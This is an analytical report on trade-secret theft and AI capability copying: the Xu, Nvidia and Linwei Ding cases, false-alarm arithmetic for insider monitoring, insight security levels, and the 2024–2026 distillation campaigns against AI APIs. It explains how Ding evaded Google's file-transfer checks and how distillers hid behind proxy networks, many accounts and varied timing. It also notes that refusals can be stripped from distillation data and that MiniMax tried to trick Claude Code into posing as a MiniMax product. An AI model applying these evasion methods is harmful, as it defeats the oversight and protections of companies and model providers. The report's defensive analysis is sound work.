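Xu generally chose people with connections to China, but such connections are a poor basis for deciding which employees to watch. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 10,000 employees have them, and a foreign service approaches nine of those 1,000 and one other employee. Watching the whole group would put 991 people under suspicion whom nobody has approached, and would miss the tenth target. The nine have done nothing wrong by receiving a message, and most may ignore it. American prosecutors have faced criticism for treating such connections as grounds for suspicion.

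General suspicion also makes people less likely to report approaches. Suppose a service approaches three employees, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of reporting it. The company will hear from at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

If the employees fear that a report will damage their careers and the chance that each one reports falls to 20 per cent, the probability that at least one does drops to about 49 per cent. The loss is large because one report can protect many people. Xu often used the alias "Qu Hui", so one engineer who reported it could have given the FBI a name to look for at other companies.

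A fair rule covers the same events for every employee. It could require them to declare paid talks, travel paid for by outsiders, consulting offers that touch on the company's work, and requests for internal material. They would report an invitation from a university in Ohio on the same form as one from a university in Nanjing. The security team can then check the organisation that sent the invitation, for instance by calling the university to ask whether the office named in it exists.

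The company's response to the first few reports will determine whether it receives more. It should answer within a day or two, approve ordinary invitations quickly, and keep the reports away from the managers who decide pay and promotion. It should normally treat an employee who comes forward late, after accepting a fee, much more leniently than one it catches. A complete amnesty would go too far, because a thief could confess to the invitation to hide what he had already handed over.

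Such a rule creates work, because researchers receive many invitations, nearly all of them genuine. A company that demands a form for every conference will soon get careless answers. Limiting the rule to invitations that involve money, travel or requests for internal material keeps the number of reports manageable, and would still have covered Zheng's trip.

### The Nvidia allegations

Senior executives need the same rules, as events at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, showed in late 2026. That October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was spying for the MSS. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips for its data centres. CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang* reports that China dismissed the claims as "groundless speculation".

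On 8 November, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. The board said it had "no reason to believe" that company secrets or national security had suffered, according to The Korea Times' *What we know — and what we don't* (2026). It said this before the inquiry was complete, so the statement does not settle the matter. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he attributed the resignation to a different relationship, with an executive who reported to him. The board's inquiry continued after his return, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Is Back at Nvidia. Major Investigations Still Surround Him*.

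Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He acknowledged the relationship with the businesswoman, said he did not believe she was a spy, and denied giving her sensitive information. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he had told neither the board nor the government about her. His security clearance required him to report foreign contacts, but he said his lawyers had advised him that he did not need to disclose this one. Lawmakers said he had told them in an earlier private interview that he sometimes left his phones and computers with her, though he had no reason to think anyone had tampered with them. The Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled* quotes him as saying, "I should have been more careful."

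The claim that she worked for Chinese intelligence still comes only from unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings in the Megaspeed case as of 1 December. Investigators are also examining whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which the company denies. Such diversion would breach export controls, but it would not show that anyone stole Nvidia's designs.

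Huang confirmed that the businesswoman had asked him for a job at Nvidia, which did not hire her. That request makes the public facts easier to fit to the recruitment steps, but people also form relationships and ask for jobs for ordinary reasons. In Xu's trial, Olson's opinion that the behaviour looked like recruitment was accompanied by evidence of an alias, cash and a list of technical questions. Nobody has published comparable evidence about Nvidia.

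Huang also said that officials had never warned him about her possible ties to Chinese intelligence, according to DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*. If so, the government treated Nvidia very differently from GE, which the FBI alerted and worked with. The agencies may have wanted to protect a source or to keep watching. But a person at risk cannot take precautions without a warning, and the potential harm grows with that person's access.

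Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, as well as a board committee for national security and export controls, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Its chief security officer will now report directly to Huang, the chief executive. This gives security more weight in the company's decisions, but a security chief may hesitate to question the person who can fire him. Reports about Huang's contacts should therefore go to the new board committee.

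## An insider at Google: the Linwei Ding case and the protection of methods and research

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files for his own benefit, whereas Xu Yanjun had needed an engineer to copy GE's files for him. Ding's trial produced no evidence that an intelligence officer had asked him to take the files. Google had hired him in 2019 to work on software for the supercomputing data centres where it trains large AI models. The secrets in his case were methods, not model weights. They covered the design of the chips in those data centres, the software that lets the chips exchange data, and the program that makes thousands of them work as one machine.

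### The traces Ding left

The dates below come mainly from the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024):

| Date | What Ding did | Trace it left | Who noticed at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account | Google's network records | Nobody |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, for about $14,800 a month | Emails from its chief executive | Nobody at Google |
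| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | Five months abroad | Nobody, as far as the indictment shows |
| By 30 May 2023 | Founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme | Company papers in China | Nobody at Google |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | A public presentation | Google, about five weeks later |
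| While he was in China | Had a former intern scan his badge at a Google entrance | Camera footage of someone else using it | Google, when it checked the footage around 29 December |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second personal account | Google's network records | Google, within six days |
| 14 December 2023 | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | An airline booking | Nobody at Google |
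| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | An email | His manager |

Around 29 December Google learned of the Beijing pitch, locked Ding's laptop and searched his network history. It found the uploads that had begun 587 days earlier. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March.

The first indictment alleged that Ding stole more than 500 files. By the trial, prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling an estimated 14,000 pages, and they based their case on 105 of those documents, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

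### How the copying got past Google's monitoring

Google already had a good deal of monitoring. It logged certain transfers out of its network, and software and analysts checked the records. It compared badge scans with logins, so a scan at one place and a login from another would raise an alert. It also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to certain countries, including China.

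Ding evaded Google's checks on file transfers by pasting text and diagrams into the notes program on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those. According to Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, a Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying the documents as Google's. The uploads still appeared in the records, but presumably looked like an employee's personal documents. Google could tell that someone else had used his badge only by watching the camera footage, which it had no reason to do until it suspected him.

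Google came close to discovering the theft on 8 December 2023, when an investigator asked Ding about the upload of 2 December. He said he had wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of Google's information. Google still did not know about the start-ups or the earlier uploads. After signing, and less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*.

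Ding learned from the interview that Google was looking at his uploads. If investigators had searched his full network history first, they would probably have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner and could have gone to the FBI before he knew about the inquiry. A signed promise to delete files is weak protection against someone who has already lied, although it can help prosecutors later.

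Google discovered the main theft 241 days after it ended, while Ding was still raising money. A stolen method is worth little until somebody builds something with it, and Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. If that is right, Google was too late to stop the copying but discovered it before a competitor could benefit.

### The two offences

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 contains two offences that can cover the same theft:

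| | Section 1831: economic espionage | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the thief means to benefit | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any, including strategic or reputational | Economic |
| State of mind | Intends or knows that the theft will benefit that government, body or agent | Intends that benefit, and intends or knows that the theft will injure the owner |
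| Maximum prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine per count for an individual | $5 million | $250,000 |

Under both sections, prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret, meaning that its owner took reasonable measures to protect it and that it was valuable because others did not know it. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also said that Google had published some of the information in patents. Prosecutors had claimed in the indictment that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose jobs related to them.

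The jury sided with the prosecution. But the law requires a company to take only reasonable measures to keep its secrets, and a company can do that while still giving many people access to methods they do not need.

Before the trial, Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the case, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets. Chhabria ruled that Section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state. Chhabria allowed them to try, but called the idea that Ding meant to benefit the state, and not just himself, "dubious".

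### From a full conviction to a partial acquittal

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14.

The evidence of theft was strong. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded more documents when investors in China wanted more technical detail about his business (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026)). An FBI agent testified that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had named as a reference, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

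Most of the evidence connecting Ding to the Chinese state came from late 2023, when he applied for a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, a scheme to attract experts to China. In his application, he promised to help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Prosecutors also said he intended to work with two state-controlled bodies on a supercomputer and AI chips.

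By then Ding had finished the main uploads. Prosecutors argued that he had planned to work with the state from the start, but Chhabria thought it "too great a leap" to infer his intent in the spring from what he did in the autumn. Prosecutors also relied on the downloads of December 2023, when Ding was already seeking state partners. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, Chhabria replied that Ding had stolen those files months earlier and that the government had never told the jury the downloads were a separate theft.

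In June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that, by late 2023, Ding intended "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

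### The sentence, the sanctions and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit, citing the broadcaster KQED, reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

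*Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nearly six years. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for a "systematic and brazen" attempt to take Google's property. Sentences for theft depend heavily on the victim's loss, so a range that low suggests the court attributed little measurable loss to Google. Xu received 20 years, although the court record does not show that he obtained GE's design.

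On 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates under an early 2023 law against trade-secret theft. The sanctions may freeze American assets and restrict banking, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The government can impose them without a criminal trial, including on companies whose managers will never appear in an American court.

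Sanctions also give the companies less opportunity to contest the facts first. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning. The indictment alleges that Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 per cent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. The denial and the allegation could both be true if the money never arrived. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

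The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his theft convictions (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

### Theft, intent and state direction

Prosecutors can prove a theft from a company's records and the thief's own accounts. To prove that he meant to benefit a foreign state, they need evidence of what he was thinking when he took the files, such as a message or an application form from that time. Proving that a state also directed the theft usually takes evidence that an officer gave instructions or paid for material, such as Xu's phones and envelopes of cash.

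The case against Ding failed on intent, even though section 1831 does not require state direction. Prosecutors have also struggled in other cases where the alleged beneficiary was state-owned. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, of economic espionage, according to Daily Journal. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case against the Pangang group, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports. But such cases can succeed. Walter Liew was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014 for economic espionage.

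A company has to respond to a theft in much the same way whoever benefits. It must preserve the evidence, cut off access and find out what the thief took. A government also needs to know whether an intelligence service ordered the theft, because a service that did will probably send someone else, and its other recruits may already be at work. If an employee acted alone, arresting him may end the matter. If the government treated every theft that leads to China as a state operation, it would send scarce counterintelligence officers after conspiracies that do not exist.

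Yet a state can gain from thefts it never orders. A talent plan rewards people who bring useful knowledge home, and some applicants may steal to qualify, though taking part is not proof of espionage. When applicants do steal, the government bears little of the risk and leaves few instructions for an investigator to find. The acquittal therefore cannot settle how much China might have gained if Ding had built his supercomputer.

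Experts at the trial also disagreed about how useful the documents would be. The prosecution's experts said they would let Ding skip large parts of the design process. A defence expert, Steve Novak, accepted that competitors would value some of the information but said nobody could replicate Google's technology from it (Miller (2026), in *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*). Both sides can be right, because a rival with its own engineers and chips could save years by learning which designs work, while a new company with neither might gain very little.

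### Fifty false alarms

If Google's records contained the uploads all along, it may seem that the company should have investigated every unusual transfer. The difficulty, as with the anomaly detector in the earlier comparison with decoys, is that most alarms come from honest people. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are thieves, and a detector that flags 90 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of everyone else:

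thieves flagged = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

honest staff flagged = 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50

Only about one flagged person in 12 is a thief, and that rests on a pessimistic assumption of five thieves among 5,000 people. With one thief, it falls to about one in 57. If the detector wrongly flags a new 1 per cent of people every month, it produces roughly 600 false alarms a year.

A second signal can help a great deal. Suppose a second detector has the same accuracy and the company investigates only people whom both detectors flag. If the two are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, almost all the false alarms disappear. The last column assumes instead that 20 per cent of the honest people flagged by the first detector also set off the second:

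| | One detector | Two, independent | Two, with shared false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thieves flagged, on average | 4.5 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Honest staff flagged, on average | 50 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Share of flagged people who are thieves | 8% | 89% | 29% |

Two false alarms are likely to occur together because one innocent event can trigger both. For example, an engineer preparing for a conference abroad may copy an unusual number of files and then log in from a foreign hotel. Someone about to change jobs may work odd hours and save personal documents.

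A single method of evasion can also get a thief past two detectors. Ding's copying removed the marks that identified Google's documents, so a second tool that relied on those marks would have missed him too. Adding similar software may therefore catch few extra thieves.

Signals from different sources are more useful. An honest engineer might save notes to a personal account, but would have no particular reason to appear in Beijing as the chief executive of a competing start-up. When Google learned that Ding had pitched such a company there, his December upload looked much more serious. A company could limit its search of public business records to the 50 or so people its detector had flagged, which is cheaper and less intrusive than investigating all 5,000.

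Routine monitoring can also detect suspicious activity without an outside clue. Google's monitoring detected only Ding's last uploads, and the company needed such a clue to find the rest. But in August 2025 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced that its monitoring had detected unauthorised activity. That month, prosecutors in Taiwan charged three people with taking information about TSMC's 2-nanometre manufacturing process, allegedly to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking equipment. TSMC has not published how many honest employees its system flags or how many thefts it misses, so the case shows only that monitoring can work.

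### Why methods are harder to contain than weights

A method can exist in several forms at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists in code, internal documents and its developers' memories. A thief can copy the code, steal a document or get a developer to talk, so blocking one route leaves the others open.

Documents describing methods are also much smaller than model weights. At 3,000 characters a page, the text of Ding's 14,000 pages would fill about 42 megabytes, while one terabyte of weights is about 24,000 times larger. Diagrams make the real files bigger, but a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of weights for weeks might let the documents through in minutes.

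A departing employee takes some knowledge with him however well the company protects its files. Much of it is ordinary professional skill, which he is free to use elsewhere, and the company can't erase the rest from his memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights. The six they added specifically for insights include exploiting former employees, drawing secrets out in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

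They also define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each of which includes the measures below it and is meant to stop the attacker grade of the same number:

| Level | Attacker | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Basic security practices |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Good industry practice and the first compartments |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal classification of data, an insider-threat programme, divided networks and checks on suppliers |
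| ISL4 | Standard operations of leading cyber powers | Measures such as isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | The strictest compartments, possibly with government help |

These levels add to the protection of weights, since a thief with a model's weights may be able to work out some of the methods behind it. A company might still protect its weights to level 4 and its insights only to level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

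An insider such as Ding falls within ISL3. His lawyers' complaint about muddled labels concerned the sort of classification that ISL3 is meant to provide. But the levels rest largely on the judgement of 20 experts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present them as a starting point and do not show that a company at ISL3 would have caught Ding.

### What compartments cost

Compartments reduce the number of people who can steal a secret. If thieves were as common at Google as in the example above, about 160 thieves could open a document available to 160,000 people. If only 200 people could open it, the expected number of thieves among them would be 0.2. The company would also have far fewer suspects after a leak, as investigators at Los Alamos did.

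Ding's job would still have given him access to some compartments. He worked on software for graphics processing units (GPUs), which Google buys from another company, and his duties gave him authorised access to information about the data centres. But two of the four secrets in the first indictment concerned tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips that Google designs itself. A narrower access rule might have kept some of the TPU documents from him.

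Dividing researchers into closed groups slows research. A group of 100 researchers contains 4,950 possible pairs. If the company divides them into five closed groups of 20, only 950 pairs can still talk freely, which removes about 81 per cent of the possible conversations. Most of those conversations would have produced nothing, but nobody knows beforehand which one would have solved a problem or saved a second team from repeating a failed experiment.

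Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the restrictions to become noticeable at ISL3 and to change how an organisation works at ISL4 and ISL5. They also warn that an insight's value has little connection with how easy it is to protect, so a company that restricts access only to its largest projects may leave a small but important idea unprotected. A company can avoid some of the restrictions by considering how long each secret will last. Splitting up a research team might be justified for an idea that could remain unique for years, but not for one that rivals will probably discover within weeks.

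Internal AI tools complicate access rules. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal one team's method to someone on another team. To prevent this, the company has to give the assistant the same access limits as the employee using it, which makes it less helpful.

Monitoring can also do harm, because an accusation can damage an honest employee's career and make colleagues less willing to report mistakes. If analysts examine the records first, they can clear many of the 50 false alarms without interviewing anyone or telling the employee's manager. At four hours each, reviewing all 50 would take about 200 hours, or five weeks of one analyst's time. A large company can spare that time, but doing so would be much harder if the detector produced 50 new alarms every month.

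Employees who trust their company can also help it catch a thief. The former intern who scanned Ding's badge knew that Ding was not at the door, but an intern may not know why a senior engineer's request matters, or may be afraid to refuse it. If a company explains the risk and lets people report such requests without getting into trouble, it might hear of one long before its software detects anything.

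### The profiling objection

Some critics say the government has pursued people because of their links to China. They directed much of this criticism at the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that the Justice Department began in 2018 and has since ended. In several of its cases, prosecutors accused scientists only of hiding ties to Chinese institutions. In one, they argued that the academic Anming Hu had defrauded NASA by failing to disclose such a tie, but a judge acquitted him.

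The government replied, according to AIP, that such concealment reflected a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything. The argument has some merit. Ding's hidden job with a competitor was a warning sign, and an employer cannot judge a conflict of interest it does not know about. But evidence of a government's general policy does not show what one scientist intended. Critics said the department was prosecuting people who had, at worst, made minor administrative errors.

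Chhabria voiced a similar worry about Ding's case in April 2025, when he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved another country (Eslinger, 2025, *Ex-Google Engineer Unlikely To Beat AI Trade Secrets Charges*). He later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

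An earlier prosecution partly addresses his concern. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who took a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project before joining Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department. His case involved no foreign state, yet his sentence was longer than Ding's. The comparison supports charging Ding with theft, but it does not justify the espionage counts, which prosecutors added 11 months after the first indictment and could not sustain.

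Profiling detects thieves poorly even when combined with another alarm. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example have family ties to China and that, improbably, four of the five thieves are among them. If the company investigates only people with such ties who also set off the first alarm, it catches 3.6 thieves on average and investigates about ten honest people. About 27 per cent of those investigated are thieves, compared with 89 per cent when the second signal is independent evidence of behaviour. The company would also never investigate the fifth thief. Some cases involve companies outside China, as when Levandowski went to an American company and the TSMC suspects allegedly helped a Japanese one.

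Reporting rules that apply to everyone are a better answer. Employees could declare outside jobs, company directorships and fund-raising on the same form they use for paid talks and travel. Google's limits on network access apply to any employee who travels to China. These limits will still affect staff with relatives there more often, so the company should explain the reason for them and offer a safe way to work while travelling.

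## Copying AI models through their APIs: the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

Linwei Ding copied documents from inside Google, but a competitor can also learn from an AI company from the outside, through distillation, which means sending questions to the company's model and training another model on the answers. The questions usually go through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its replies. American officials say that Chinese AI companies have distilled American models since at least late 2024, using resellers and false accounts to hide who was sending the questions.

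### How a student model learns from a teacher

Developers call the model that answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from it the "student". They send the teacher a large set of prompts, discard its poor answers, and train the student to reproduce the rest. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token the teacher chose. The usual measure of error is

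loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token).

If the student gave that token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the other tokens, which give it more information per example. Outsiders normally see only the text, so they need more examples.

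Someone copying a model may need few of its answers if they start with an already capable model. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a paper that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in November 2024. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 training examples in two languages to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

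A teacher model can supply grades and written reasoning as well as answers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Anthropic's Claude model grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, which trains the student model to produce answers that score well, even if it never imitates the teacher's text. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This written reasoning, or "chain of thought", can teach a student how to approach a problem as well as what the answer is. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a prime target.

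### What distillation leaves behind

The student gains the skills that the prompts exercised, but does not receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training methods. A student trained on coding answers may therefore do well on coding tests and remain weak elsewhere. According to the Reuters review, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Frontier Model Forum says the result depends partly on how many answers the copier collects and how much computing power it has.

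The student model may also lack the teacher's safeguards. A developer who wants a model that never refuses can leave every refusal out of the training examples.

| | Stealing the weights | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the copier gets | The whole model | Selected skills, in a model of his own |
| How he gets it | Breaks in or recruits an insider | Sends requests, which the provider answers |
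| What else he needs | Computers to run the model | A capable model to start from, and computers to train it |
| What the defender can notice | Very large files leaving | Odd patterns among ordinary requests |
| What late detection can save | Only future versions | The answers he has not yet collected |

The last row matters most for the timing condition. A provider cannot take back an answer, but a campaign needs a great many answers, so stopping the campaign halfway can prevent much of the copying. This helps less if the copier collected the most valuable answers first.

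### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Main grounds for attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and ways to steer around politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
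| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and multi-step work with software tools | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Metadata, network infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the three companies used commercial proxy services that resell access. Anthropic says it identified each company with "high confidence", and that in some cases other firms had seen the same people on their own platforms.

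It is hard to see who would fake three campaigns on this scale and time one to fit MiniMax's product plans, though someone could plant a misleading name in one account's metadata. But Anthropic published no logs that an outsider could check. It also competes with the accused companies and used the report to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

Other companies made similar accusations that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

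DeepSeek made less than 1 per cent of the exchanges Anthropic counted, but it could still have gained a lot from them. Its 150,000 exchanges are 30 times the number of o1 answers that the Shanghai researchers selected.

Anthropic learned the most from the MiniMax campaign because it found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. A provider that watches a campaign can learn what a rival lacks, but it also gives the rival more training data every day the campaign continues.

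### Seven requests a day

Dividing Anthropic's totals gives a surprisingly low figure for each account:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges.

Anthropic does not say how long the accounts lasted. If each was active for 90 days, they averaged about seven exchanges a day, which is modest even for an ordinary user. A limit of 100 a day would not have affected such an account, and a limit of five would have annoyed many honest customers.

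There were large differences around this average. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. With 500 accounts, the average would be 6,800, or about 76 a day over the same 90 days, which a programmer could easily reach.

Defenders therefore look for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. Similar prompts can also reveal a group. Anthropic's example is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning completely, which is unremarkable on its own. If 300 accounts each send a version of it 100 times, no single account looks strange, but the provider receives 30,000 similar requests aimed at one narrow skill.

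Legitimate accounts can be linked too. A company may pay for 300 employees with one card, and they may all start work at nine and use the same internal software, which adds the same instruction to every request. Shared payment, timing and instructions are therefore weak evidence even together, because having the same employer can explain all three. Investigators can learn more by checking whether the requests serve any business purpose other than training a model.

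Proxy services make distillation harder to detect. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Some of those customers may only have wanted to use Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it, which breaks Anthropic's rules but does not copy the model.

### The advisory of September 2026

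The American government published its own account on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies say the six extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok.

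The companies allegedly bought access through a grey market of resale proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Their software sent requests through several providers, removed identifying details, and automatically switched routes when one was blocked. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into operating as if it were a MiniMax product.

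The advisory is unusually specific about which models the companies copied, but some of the details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period. DeepSeek might have used them for later versions of V3, but it cannot have used them for the original R1, which it released in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so nobody needs a false account to use it.

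The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data, which they do not estimate. If each of the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek contained 1,000 tokens of answers, at $15 per million tokens, those answers would have cost only $2,250. The data DeepSeek took from other providers would add to that, but the agencies' objection makes more sense if they mean what it would have cost to produce such data without a teacher model.

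Their largest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The amount of text alone can neither establish nor refute this. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek first trained V3. But a small set of excellent examples can change a model's behaviour far more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

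People who know the industry also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published a comparison between a model trained on answers from American models and the same model trained without them, which would settle the question.

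### Weighing the countermeasures

The agencies recommend three immediate actions: detect unusual use, alter the answers given to suspected distillers, and share signs of distillation between companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) gives more detail on the individual measures. Each can hurt honest customers, and a distiller has some way to respond to each:

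| Measure | Honest users who may suffer | What a distiller can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check identities more strictly | Students, small start-ups and people who value privacy | Buy or borrow verified accounts |
| Flag accounts that never rest or reach their limit at once | Businesses that run automated software, and keen new subscribers | Add pauses and increase use slowly |
| Link accounts that behave alike | Employees of one company | Vary payments, timing and wording |
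| Limit how much reasoning the model shows | People who need to check an answer | Ask for a separate explanation |
| Add controlled random noise to answers ("differential privacy") | Everyone, through less accurate answers | Collect several answers and combine them |
| Alter answers or substitute a weaker model | Heavy users and testers mistaken for distillers | Test the answers and change accounts |
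| Share suspicious addresses and patterns | Customers whom one provider wrongly accused | Change addresses and routes |

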